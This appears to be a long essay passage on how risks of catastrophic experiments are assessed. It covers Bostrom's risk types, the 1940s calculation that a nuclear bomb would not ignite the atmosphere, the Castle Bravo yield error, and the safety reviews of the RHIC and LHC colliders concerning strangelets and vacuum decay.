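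How much the lack of coordination matters depends on what that world would have done with better coordination. If it would have run the same experiment twenty years later, with the same mistaken analysis, the lack of coordination only brought the catastrophe forward. If taxpayers would never have paid for the machine, the lack of coordination was one of the causes. But they would probably have objected to the price rather than the danger, since they had no more reason than the physicists to expect the end of the world, so coordination would have saved them by accident.

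Bostrom classifies a race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as type-2a. The leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it was safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take greater risks. The danger is also hard to call hidden when developers publicly warn of it, although a particular flaw could still go undiscovered. Nielsen (2025) sees the fundamental danger in the power superintelligence would give and in lower barriers to creating dangerous technologies, which is closer to type-1.

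Coordinated actors might also go ahead knowing the risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people already alive and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He finds that, on this view, "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". Suppose a united world correctly estimated a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, accepted it for the sake of the benefits, and the catastrophe happened. The disaster would fit none of his four types, because it would involve no hidden risk, malice or failure of coordination. A technology that passes the test of coordinated actors is therefore type-0 only if those actors also misjudged the danger.

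### Structural risk

Bostrom's distinction between bad luck and poor coordination resembles one that other researchers have drawn for AI. Analysts had tended to divide AI risks into misuse, where someone uses a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this left out structural risk, which arises from the way technology changes people's circumstances and incentives. Their example is Europe's railways before the First World War, which worked as intended. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, and some historians think this helped start and widen the war.

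Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish structural risks from misuse and accidents by asking whether a change in one agent's behavior would make much difference. In misuse and accidents it usually would, because a malicious person could have acted differently or an engineer could have been more careful. A structural risk would remain much the same if any one person or government acted differently.

A type-0 catastrophe does not fit neatly into this scheme. The technology may work as intended, like the railways. Yet a single laboratory could prevent the catastrophe, at least for a while, by not running the experiment, but it has no apparent reason to hold back. Bostrom adds that caution by the first group to reach a dangerous technology helps only if less cautious groups do not rush in after it. As the danger stays hidden for longer and more groups become able to run the experiment, any one group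 can make less difference and the risk becomes more structural.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also show how easily people can mistake an event caused partly by competition for a purely technical failure. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in 2018, commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that overly sensitive braking would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

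### How clear the verdicts are

Competition could also cause a catastrophe that looks like type-0. A laboratory might shorten the safety review of an experiment because another laboratory was about to announce a discovery, and so miss a flaw that another month of work would have exposed. Better coordinated scientists with the same shortened review would still have run the experiment, so the case looks like type-0. But without the competition, they might have taken the extra month and then canceled the experiment.

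The same doubt applies to the version of "Castle Bravissimo" in which the physicists overlook the danger. They made their calculations during a world war, and in a peaceful, well-coordinated world they might have had years to check them. Bostrom's phrase "in the belief that the benefits would outweigh costs" suggests that he wants to keep the actors' beliefs fixed and change only their ability to cooperate. That makes the test easier to apply, but it misses cases in which rivalry had already led the actors to check their beliefs less carefully.

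The test also depends on who counts as a key actor. If only the scientists count, a united group of reckless physicists would pass it. Bostrom notes elsewhere that people may take excessive risks because they gain the profit or prestige while the rest of the world shares the danger. His remark about taxpayers implies that "adequately coordinated" should cover the people who bear the risk as well as those who take it, which means everyone when the risk is to the whole planet.

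Real actors are never fully coordinated, so it may be more useful to estimate how much of the risk comes from poor coordination than to class each case as simply type-0 or type-2a. If countries as they are now would certainly run a fatal experiment, and well coordinated countries with the same beliefs would have a 90 per cent chance of running it, poor coordination accounts for only a tenth of the risk and the case is mostly type-0. If coordination would instead cut the probability from 50 per cent to 5 per cent, poor coordination accounts for nine-tenths of the risk and the case is mostly type-2a. Nobody could measure these probabilities precisely, but a rough estimate might be enough to show whether a treaty or another round of calculations is more likely to prevent the disaster.

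## Nuclear ignition of the atmosphere and the Castle Bravo error

In 1942, a few American physicists began calculating whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, thinks this was probably the first time anyone seriously examined how an experiment could end life on Earth. The physicists concluded that the atmosphere would not ignite, and the first nuclear test, in 1945, bore this out. In 1954, scientists in the same weapons program badly underestimated the power of the hydrogen bomb tested at Castle Bravo. Bostrom uses their mistake to ask how much anyone should have trusted the earlier calculation.

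### Teller's worry

The idea that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere came out of early work on the hydrogen bomb. Fission releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei such as uranium, and fusion releases it by joining light ones. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), Enrico Fermi suggested in 1941 that a fission explosion could start fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Edward Teller took up Fermi's suggestion, and in July 1942 he discussed it at Berkeley with a small group of theorists that included Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski. He also raised the possibility that a bomb that could start fusion in deuterium might start it in the air or the sea as well.

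Nuclei are positively charged, so they repel each other, and at ordinary temperatures they never get close enough to fuse. In a hotter gas they move faster and collide harder. *Descriptions of Nuclear Explosions*, a chapter of the handbook *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, gives the maximum temperature in a fission bomb as several tens of millions of degrees, compared with about 5,000°C in a conventional explosive. The center of the Sun, where hydrogen fuses, is at about 15 million degrees.

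Air is mostly nitrogen. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse into a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), which fly apart with a combined 17.7 million electron volts (MeV) of energy. That is about a tenth of the energy released when a uranium nucleus splits, but millions of times what a molecule releases in an ordinary fire. The fragments hit nearby nuclei and heat them. Teller feared that those nuclei would then fuse too, spreading the reaction through the whole atmosphere.

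A damp log goes out if it loses heat faster than its own flames supply it. In the same way, a region of burning air could keep going only if fusion heated it faster than it lost energy. The physicists therefore compared two rates at each temperature:

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain from fusion

If this ratio fell below 1, the fire could spread. Above 1, it would die out.

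### The energy balance

Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a secret Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602). Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately overestimated the danger wherever they were unsure.

*Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, goes through their assumptions. They assumed that any two nitrogen nuclei that collided hard enough to overcome their repulsion would fuse, which gave a cross-section, or effective target area, of about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimeters). They also assumed that every fusion released the full 17.7 MeV, though most of the possible reactions release less. They allowed for slower nuclei occasionally fusing through quantum tunneling. They set aside oxygen because its nuclei are more stable than nitrogen's.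 They also considered hydrogen, in case a bomb raised clouds of steam from the sea, and found its reactions with nitrogen less dangerous.

Radiation would counteract the heating from fusion. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain that the fragments from a fusion share their energy quickly with other nuclei, which have a similar mass, and much more slowly with electrons. The electrons give off X-rays when nuclei deflect them, and this energy escapes because air is transparent to the X-rays. For each temperature of the nuclei, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated how hot the electrons would become and how fast they would radiate.

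They found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature, but that the margin shrank as the air got hotter. They called it "disquieting" that the safety factor fell to "only about 1.6 just beyond a 10-MeV temperature", as Wiescher quotes in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*. Physicists often express very high temperatures as energies, and 10 MeV corresponds to about 116 billion degrees, thousands of times hotter than a fission bomb.

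A margin of 60 per cent would be alarming if a bomb could heat a large enough volume of air to that temperature. The alpha particles from nitrogen fusion travel about 57 meters through air before they stop, so in a smaller fireball they would carry much of their energy out into cold air. Heating a sphere of that radius to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of uranium, even if all the energy went into the air. The three physicists thought that at most 1 per cent would. The first atomic bomb fissioned about one kilogram of plutonium, so it fell short by a factor of roughly 100 million.

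A fireball that large would also lose energy as photons crossing it collided with hot electrons and took some of their energy. According to the LessWrong post, this effect could increase the safety margin by up to 340 per cent. So even if someone built the gigantic bomb and nitrogen began to burn, the energy losses would grow as the fire spread and would put it out.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were less confident at the end of their report. They saw a remote chance that the air might burn in a more complicated way they had not analyzed. They also warned that a fire that stopped within a few hundred meters might still be a worldwide catastrophe because of the shock and radioactive contamination. The warning was reasonable, since fusing all the nitrogen within 300 meters of a bomb would release about 1.5 million megatons, or roughly 100,000 times the energy of the largest American test.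 They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

### What the physicists knew before the first test

The first nuclear test, code-named Trinity, took place in New Mexico on July 16, 1945. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) says that Teller and Konopinski published their findings about six months before a test, but their report dates from August 1946. The report alone therefore cannot establish what anyone knew at the time of Trinity.

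Other evidence shows that the question had received a lot of attention. Bethe, who went on to lead the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated in 1942 that the chance of a chain reaction was very low. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of the laboratory, was worried enough to take a train from Berkeley to see Arthur Compton, who ran the plutonium project in Chicago and was the leading expert on how very hot gases lose energy by radiation. Compton drove him to a lake in Michigan, where they could talk in secret. According to Nautilus, which draws on Compton's later account, they discussed hydrogen in the oceans as well as nitrogen in the air. Wiescher and Langanke report that the two men decided more experiments were needed to rule out a runaway reaction.

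According to Wiescher, physicists at the University of Notre Dame later used a particle accelerator to study how electrons and photons interact with matter, and their results supported Compton's estimates of the energy losses. No one measured the fusion of nitrogen nuclei, the reaction that would have released the energy, until after the war.

Theorists also returned to the problem soon after Los Alamos opened in 1943. They assumed that nitrogen fused as readily as theory allowed, and calculated that at 3 MeV, or about 35 billion degrees, energy losses would exceed gains by a factor of 60. That temperature was more than 100 times what they expected in a fission bomb. Konopinski probably did much of this work. In a 1991 interview quoted by Physics Forums user undefined314, Bethe recalled that Teller had given the problem to Konopinski, "a very good calculator", and that one or two papers had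 settled it.

By July 1945, the physicists had a calculation that used pessimistic assumptions and still left a wide safety margin, and some measurements supported its figures for energy loss. Accounts differ on how much this established. Wiescher and Langanke say that without data on nitrogen fusion, nobody could call ignition impossible. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, which relies on Bethe's interview, says that physicists already knew it was impossible.

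Bethe's view seems closer to the truth, at least for nitrogen fusion. The missing measurement could have changed the answer only if nitrogen fused far more readily than the theorists had assumed, and they had already assumed that every sufficiently hard collision would cause fusion. The remaining danger was that they had overlooked some other process. Teller conceded something like this in October 1945, when he told Fermi that Trinity had been riskier than a hydrogen bomb would be, because in July they had been extrapolating further from known facts. But he was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time, which gave him a motive to make Trinity look riskier.

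Ignition had become a joke by the day of the test, when Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would wipe out all life on Earth. James Conant, a chemist who helped direct the wartime project, expected a quick flash. When the light instead filled the sky for seconds, he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

### Compton's "three in a million"

Popular accounts often give the risk at Trinity as three in a million. The figure comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in *American Weekly* in 1959. According to Kent, Compton told her he had decided not to go ahead if the chance of a global catastrophe proved greater than three in a million, and that the calculations had put it slightly lower.

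Kent finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. LA-602 contains no probability of catastrophe and no basis for deriving one. A safety factor of 60 means that the theorists would have had to be wrong by a factor of 60 for the air to burn. They did not try to quantify how likely they were to be that wrong.

In April 2000 Kent asked Bethe, then in his nineties, about this through the physicist Kurt Gottfried. Bethe replied that the analysis in LA-602 was definitive. He thought it gave no basis for a meaningful statement about probabilities, because a bomb could not plausibly create the conditions needed for ignition. He suggested that Compton had made up his figure "off the top of his head" and called it "far, far too large".

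Those two remarks are slightly inconsistent, since calling a probability too large is itself a claim about probability. Bethe presumably meant that the true chance was practically zero. He was also defending his own judgment from 1942, but he gave a physical reason that others could check, and nobody has produced the calculation that Compton described.

Kent still thinks Compton probably did say it. If Buck had misunderstood him, Compton could easily have corrected her, and he had a strong reason to, because her article made him look as if he had gambled with the future of humanity. The LessWrong post, however, suggests treating Compton's account as apocryphal, partly because he named reactions that LA-602 dismisses as too rare to matter. Even if the quotation is accurate, it is better evidence of how much risk Compton would have accepted during a world war than of how large the risk was.

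### Later checks

The question came up again in 1946, before the United States tested a bomb underwater at Bikini Atoll. Water is far denser than air and contains much more hydrogen. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, wrote to Bethe that he knew little nuclear physics, but that the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider. He feared the public would turn against science if it learned the evidence for safety had been flimsy. The admiral in charge assured the public that the bomb would not turn the sea to gas and sink the world's ships.

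Physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee obtained the missing data in the 1950s, using an accelerator that began operating in 1952. Alexander Zucker, who measured how often nitrogen nuclei fused, later said that for security reasons nobody had told him directly why the government wanted the data. Wiescher and Langanke report that fusion was less likely than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. The LessWrong post cites measurements from 1976 and concludes that the cross-section probably never reaches 1 barn, which is half the value in LA-602.

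In 1975 the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley revived the fear in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Bethe wrote a rebuttal for the same magazine, and a government official asked the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory for its opinion. The laboratory's director replied in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) with the results of new computer calculations.

For the atmosphere, his staff assumed that nitrogen fused five times as readily as the size of its nuclei would suggest, and kept fusing even at energies where electrical repulsion would almost always prevent it. They simulated a 375-megaton explosion that released all its energy in a small fraction of a microsecond. Reactions in the air stopped almost at once, after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the energy of the bomb.

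For the ocean, they considered a 500-megaton explosion in water with more than 100 times the real concentration of deuterium. Fusion in the water added 0.006 per cent to the explosion's energy. Even a sea of pure heavy water, in which deuterium replaces ordinary hydrogen, did not burn.

Batzel also addressed one of the more complicated kinds of burning that LA-602 had left open. The physicist J. R. McNally had proposed a chain reaction in which fast particles would strike nitrogen and oxygen nuclei and release more fast particles, much as neutrons do in uranium. By 1975 experimenters had measured the main reactions in the chain that McNally thought most dangerous. These reactions were more than ten times too weak to sustain the chain, and competing reactions would also have absorbed the particles.

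Another of Batzel's arguments does not depend on reaction rates. If all the nitrogen in a volume of air fused and the energy stayed there, the air and the radiation in it would reach equilibrium at less than 1.5 thousand electron volts, or about 17 million degrees, with over 99 per cent of the energy in the radiation. Nitrogen nuclei have to collide with about 8.6 million electron volts to overcome their repulsion fully, which is thousands of times more than they would typically have at that temperature. An undiscovered reaction that released twice as much energy would make the air only about 19 per cent hotter, because the energy of radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature. The nitrogen could exceed the equilibrium temperature only by burning faster than radiation could cool it, and the calculations of energy loss rule that out.

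Weaver and Wood (1979), in *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*, asked what it would take to burn an atmosphere or an ocean. They concluded that the Earth's air and seas could not sustain a spreading nuclear explosion "under any circumstances". But an ocean with about twenty times as much deuterium as ours could burn if something released 20 million megatons in it. Teller's question was therefore sensible to ask about planets in general, and the answer for Earth depends partly on how much deuterium its seas contain.

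### Castle Bravo

The Castle Bravo test took place at Bikini Atoll on March 1, 1954. Bostrom writes that the bomb's designers had calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with an uncertainty range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

The mistake concerned lithium. The easiest fusion reaction to start is between deuterium and tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen:

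deuterium + tritium → helium-4 + neutron + 17.6 MeV

Tritium is scarce and decays within years, so a hydrogen bomb can make its own while it explodes. Its designers combine deuterium with lithium in a solid fuel and use a fission bomb to heat it and flood it with neutrons. As *Introduction to Fusion Ignition Principles* (2024) describes, the lighter form of lithium readily absorbs a neutron and breaks up:

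lithium-6 + neutron → helium-4 + tritium

This releases a little under 5 MeV, and the tritium then fuses with the deuterium. But most natural lithium is lithium-7, which has one more neutron in its nucleus. Bravo's designers assumed that it would contribute nothing. In fact, a sufficiently fast neutron can break it up as well:

lithium-7 + fast neutron → helium-4 + tritium + slower neutron

This reaction absorbs about 2.5 MeV, but the tritium it produces releases 17.6 MeV when it fuses with deuterium, and the slowed neutron can break up another lithium nucleus. Deuterium-tritium fusion also produces neutrons of about 14 MeV, which have more than enough energy to break up lithium-7. Once fusion began, the supposedly inactive lithium-7 therefore produced tritium too. According to Bostrom, it contributed more energy than lithium-6.

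The blast destroyed much of the equipment meant to measure it. The extra neutrons also split more of the uranium in the bomb, which increased both the yield and the radioactive debris. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, and caused an international incident.

### Could the ignition calculation have been wrong in the same way?

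Bostrom says we may regard it as lucky that the error was in the Castle Bravo calculation rather than the one for Trinity. "Castle Bravissimo" is his hypothetical scenario in which the atmosphere could have caught fire, and he isn't claiming that it nearly did.

Nuclear physicists in the same weapons program made the ignition and Bravo calculations within about a decade of each other, and both required them to decide which reactions mattered. For Bravo, they left out an important one. The true yield was almost twice the upper limit of their stated range, which covered only the uncertainties they knew about. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were worried about the same kind of omission when they mentioned more complicated forms of burning.

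The safety margins, however, were very different. Bravo's yield was 2.5 times the central estimate. If the wartime theorists had underestimated fusion in air by the same factor, losses at 3 MeV would still have exceeded gains by a factor of 24 instead of 60. Just beyond 10 MeV, the safety factor would have fallen from 1.6 to 0.64, low enough for the reaction to spread if nothing else removed energy. So an error the size of Bravo's could have mattered, but only at temperatures thousands of times higher than Trinity's and in a volume of air that no bomb could heat.

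The physicists also had different goals. Bravo's designers wanted the most accurate prediction they could make, so treating lithium-7 as inactive seemed reasonable, but any contribution from it would push the yield above their estimate. The ignition theorists wanted an upper limit on the danger. They did not know how readily nitrogen fused, so they used the highest rate they thought possible, which later measurements showed was too high. Under the same policy, Bravo's designers would have assumed that all the lithium could burn.

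A hydrogen bomb is also unusually sensitive to this kind of mistake. It is designed to make its fuel burn, so an additional source of tritium makes the explosion bigger. By contrast, air at the temperature of a fission bomb is so far from sustaining fusion that an additional reaction would matter only if it were enormously stronger than the known ones.

None of this rules out an error that nobody had imagined, and Castle Bravo shows that experts make such errors. But it is a single case, and people remember it because the calculation failed. Early in the war, the theorist Robert Serber used several rough guesses to estimate how much uranium or plutonium a bomb would need, and his estimate was about right, partly by luck. To learn how often such calculations go wrong, one would have to count the successes as well as the failures, and then ask how many failures were large enough to overcome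 a margin like Trinity's.

In July 1945 the physicists had good reason to be confident that the Trinity test would not ignite the atmosphere, though less reason than they had by 1979. They had never measured nitrogen fusion, and the explosion itself was the first full test of their reasoning. An error as large as Castle Bravo's would not have endangered the world, because the atmosphere could have ignited only if they were wrong about several things at once, including how strongly nuclei repel each other, which was among the best understood facts in physics.

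## Particle colliders, strangelets and vacuum decay

In July 1999, *Scientific American* printed a letter from Walter Wagner, who feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) might create a small black hole. The collider, at Brookhaven National Laboratory, would soon steer two beams of gold nuclei into each other at almost the speed of light. Wagner's figures suggested that it would not have enough energy to make a black hole, but *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) quotes him as saying "my calculations might be wrong".

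The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that black holes at RHIC were not credible. He then mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that the machine would produce strangelets, small lumps of a hypothetical kind of matter. He called a disaster implausible but compared strangelets to "ice-9", a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact. Questions about RHIC's safety soon spread through the media. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009) points out that the strangelet scare seems to have started with Wilczek's attempt to reassure people.

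Brookhaven's director asked Wilczek and three other physicists, including Jaffe and Busza, to examine the danger. In their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, they considered strangelets, black holes and vacuum decay, and saw no reason to delay the machine. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) separately studied strangelets in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*. CERN later faced the same questions about its Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which collides protons, and for part of each year lead nuclei, at much higher energies.

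### The cosmic-ray argument

A collision can set off something new only if it concentrates energy in a tiny volume. Jaffe and colleagues remark that if total energy determined the danger, hitting a fastball would be far more dangerous than any collider experiment. Each proton collision at the LHC releases about as much energy as two colliding mosquitoes, according to *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008).

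Nature concentrates energy in the same way. Cosmic rays are protons and heavier nuclei that fly through space, some with far more energy than any machine can give them, and they have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years. Suppose that *N* natural collisions have matched those in a machine, and that none has caused a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe per collision is then unlikely to be more than a few times 1/*N*. (If it were 3/*N*, the chance of *N* harmless collisions in a row would be only about 5 per cent.) For a machine that makes *n* collisions, this gives a rough upper limit:

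total risk ≲ *n* ÷ *N*

The LHC collides protons at 14 trillion electron volts. A cosmic ray that strikes a stationary proton needs about 10¹⁷ electron volts to match that collision energy. Ellis and colleagues start from the measured rate of such cosmic rays, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ per square centimeter per second. The Earth has a surface area of 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimeters and is 4.5 billion years old, so more than 3 × 10²² such cosmic rays have hit it. Each of the LHC's two main detectors was due to record about 10¹⁷ collisions in its lifetime. Cosmic rays have therefore produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programs on Earth.

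Earth's survival alone would limit the risk to something like 1 in 100,000, which is a weak limit when the planet is at stake. But the Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, and cosmic rays striking it have already produced the equivalent of about a billion LHC programs. For all the stars in the visible universe, the total is about 10³¹, with another 3 × 10¹³ every second. If the most energetic cosmic rays are heavy nuclei instead of protons, these totals fall by a factor of up to about 56 (for iron), because each proton or neutron carries only a share of the energy.

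The argument works only if the natural collisions match the artificial ones, their products had the same opportunity to do harm, and someone could tell if harm had occurred. For each of the three feared processes, at least one of these assumptions is questionable.

### Vacuum decay

Physicists treat empty space as a medium that can exist in different states, somewhat as water can be liquid or solid. Its present state might not be the one with the lowest energy. If it isn't, space is metastable, which means it will stay as it is until something disturbs it violently enough. The fear is that a particle collision could push a tiny region into the lower-energy state. The change would then spread outward at the speed of light, too fast for any warning, and destroy everything in its path.

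A collider could cause vacuum decay only if space were metastable and the collider were able to trigger the change. Jaffe and colleagues thought that a trigger would need far more concentrated energy than RHIC could supply, but they conceded that theory alone could not give a compelling limit, because too little was known about forces at higher energies.

The limit they relied on came from the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees, who had taken up the question in 1983 because of the plans for RHIC. Hut and Rees counted the cosmic-ray collisions in our past light cone, the region of space and time from which something moving at the speed of light could have reached us by now. Most of these collisions happened in open space, between one cosmic ray and another. About 10⁴⁷ were collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energy or above. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten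 years, so the risk comes to at most:

(2 × 10¹¹) ÷ 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶

A stricter estimate would count only collisions between nuclei about as heavy as gold, rather than iron. Such nuclei are about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays, and each collision needs two of them, so the count falls by a factor of 10¹⁰ and the limit rises to 2 × 10⁻²⁶. For protons, Hut and Rees concluded that even collisions of 10⁸ TeV, about 7 million times the energy of the LHC, had happened often enough to count as safe.

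For vacuum decay, the speed of the colliding particles relative to the Earth does not matter, since a bubble of new vacuum would spread from wherever it formed. However, our survival is weaker evidence of safety than the enormous number of cosmic-ray collisions suggests, because nobody could be alive to count cosmic rays in a region that vacuum decay had already reached.

### How a strangelet could grow

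Protons and neutrons consist of up and down quarks, the two lightest kinds. The strange quark is heavier, and particles that contain one normally decay within about a nanosecond. But two quarks of the same kind cannot occupy the same state, so packing many of them together forces some into high-energy states. Adding a third kind of quark makes more low-energy states available, and this reduction in energy might outweigh the strange quarks' extra mass. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that "strange matter", with roughly equal numbers of all three kinds, might be more stable than ordinary nuclei.

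Ordinary matter would not have turned into strange matter spontaneously. A nucleus with one or two strange quarks has more energy than a normal one, so the change would lower the energy only if many quarks became strange at once. Dar and colleagues put the number at about 56 for an iron nucleus.

A strangelet could get around this barrier if it were negatively charged and already large enough to absorb nuclei whole. A positive strangelet would collect a cloud of electrons, as ordinary nuclei do, and the cloud would keep other nuclei away. A negative one would attract the nearest nucleus and might absorb it. This would briefly make the strangelet positive, until it captured enough electrons to become negative again and could absorb another nucleus.

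Dar and colleagues worked out how this process would end. At about 0.3 billionths of a gram, the strangelet would be heavy enough to sink through rock to the center of the Earth. Above 1.5 billionths of a gram, it would be larger than an atom and could keep absorbing matter whatever its charge. The whole planet might eventually become a ball with a radius of about 100 meters, possibly releasing energy like a small supernova as it shrank.

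Jaffe and colleagues knew of no absolute barrier to this growth. The growth might stop if the strangelet reached a size at which its stable form was positively charged, or if the energy released broke it into unstable fragments, but they could not show that either would happen. They argued instead that a dangerous strangelet would never appear, because its appearance would require four conditions to all be true.

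- Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk without the pressure found inside a neutron star. Nobody has found any, and the reviewers considered stability unlikely but not impossible.
- Very small lumps would have to last long enough to come to rest, about a ten-millionth of a second. Surface effects make small lumps less stable, and theory does not favor any with fewer than about 10 to 30 nucleons' worth of quarks (a nucleon is a proton or neutron).
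- The stable charge would have to be negative. Strange quarks are heavier, so a lump should contain slightly fewer of them, which leaves it positive. Stronger forces between the quarks could reverse this, but they would also tend to make the lump fall apart.
- A collision would have to make one. Gold collisions produce temperatures above a trillion degrees, and a strangelet is a cold, loosely bound object. The reviewers repeated a comparison with making an ice cube in a furnace.

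They put a number on the last of these. In experiments at an older Brookhaven accelerator, the AGS, each extra nucleon that stuck to a growing clump made the clump about 50 times rarer. Each strange quark might make it another five times rarer. Collisions readily produce clumps of two nucleons, so a strangelet with 20 nucleons' worth of quarks, of which 22 are strange, needs 18 more:

(1/50)¹⁸ × (1/5)²² ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶ per collision

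The chance of RHIC producing a strangelet over its lifetime would be about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. This figure is extrapolated over dozens of orders of magnitude from data on much smaller clumps, but it errs toward overstating the risk in one respect, because it assumes that ordinary particles that stick together always rearrange into strange matter.

Direct searches could not rule out strangelet production at RHIC. Earlier experiments had found no strangelets, but even the most sensitive showed only that fewer than about one in a billion collisions produced one. RHIC would make 200 billion collisions, so a rate just below that limit would still have produced about 200 strangelets.

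Wagner objected that positive strangelets might be dangerous too, if they could fuse with light elements. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that, at room temperature, a strangelet with a charge of 6 would fuse with hydrogen at a rate of about one in 10 to the power of 200,000 per second. Electrical repulsion would slow each later fusion even more. Kent suggested that the strangelet might still grow if something carried it into the Sun, where the heat would strip away its electrons. No one knows of any mechanism that could take it there, and Ellis and colleagues treated the idea as another unlikely assumption.

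### Why the Moon was not enough

The Moon's survival seemed to offer evidence that did not depend on theories about quarks. The Moon has no atmosphere, so cosmic-ray nuclei strike its surface directly, and its soil contains iron. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei had occurred there at AGS energies or above in five billion years, yet the Moon has not turned into strange matter.

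But a strangelet made on the Moon would probably be moving much faster than one made in a collider. When two equal beams meet head-on, their momentum cancels, so some of the debris may be almost at rest. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, the debris carries the ray's momentum forward. A strangelet formed in the middle of such a collision, at RHIC's energy, would leave at more than 99.9 per cent of the speed of light and would probably break apart when it hit another nucleus. Dar and colleagues estimated that strangelets could survive such impacts only below about a tenth of the speed of light.

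The size of this gap follows from a formula in Jaffe and colleagues' review. For a typical dangerous strangelet, the chance of coming to rest in lunar soil intact is about

*P* ≈ e^(−350(γ − 1))

where γ, the Lorentz factor, is 1 for an object at rest and increases with speed. At a tenth of the speed of light γ is 1.005, and about one strangelet in six survives. For debris from a RHIC-like collision on the Moon γ is about 100, and the chance is roughly 1 in 10 to the power of 15,000. Even 10²⁸ collisions would then reveal nothing.

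The strength of the evidence from the Moon's survival therefore depends on how fast strangelets emerge. Jaffe and colleagues thought it far more plausible that strangelets would emerge at a range of speeds, with some nearly at rest on the Moon. They assumed that lunar soil would destroy all but one in a million of the strangelets that would have survived at RHIC, and obtained these limits.

| Collisions on the Moon | Number in five billion years | Upper limit on the risk from RHIC |
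|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, AGS energy | 10²⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Very heavy nuclei on iron, AGS energy | 10²³ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10²² | 10⁻⁵ |
| Very heavy nuclei on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 1 (no limit) |

The reviewers took the first row most seriously because they expected strangelets to be easier to make at lower energies and saw little difference between iron and gold. For someone who rejects both judgments, the Moon's survival offers no reassurance, even under the more favorable assumption about speed.

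### Head-on collisions in space

Dar and colleagues looked for natural equivalents of collider experiments. Occasionally two cosmic rays with nearly equal energies collide almost head-on in open space. Any strangelet they produced would move slowly, drift through the galaxy's gas and end up inside a newly forming star, which it would then consume. The star's destruction would release about 100 times the visible and kinetic energy of a supernova.

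To be pessimistic, they assumed that only very heavy nuclei at RHIC's energy or above could make strangelets. Let *p* be the chance that one such collision makes a dangerous one. Over 10 billion years, head-on collisions would have left about 10⁻⁴¹ × *p* strangelets in each cubic centimeter of the galaxy. A star like the Sun gathers its material from about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimeters, so it would contain about 10¹⁶ × *p* of them. A typical galaxy has some 25 billion stars, which gives

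(2.5 × 10¹⁰) × (10¹⁶ × *p*) ÷ 10¹⁰ years = 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × *p* stars destroyed per year

Astronomers see fewer than five supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years. Dar and colleagues reasoned that someone would have noticed if strangelets were adding more than half that number, or 0.0025 per galaxy per year. So *p* must be below 10⁻¹⁹.

RHIC was to make about 20 billion collisions a year, and one safety analysis concluded that it could run safely for 500 million years. But if the chance of catastrophe per collision were exactly at the analysis's upper limit, running for that long would produce one expected catastrophe. For ten years of running, the limit on the risk is 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 50 million. This limit could be 100 times weaker if strangelets consume stars much more slowly than expected. Jaffe and colleagues argued for a much stronger limit. They also counted iron nuclei and lower energies,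 which brought the ten-year limit below 10⁻²¹.

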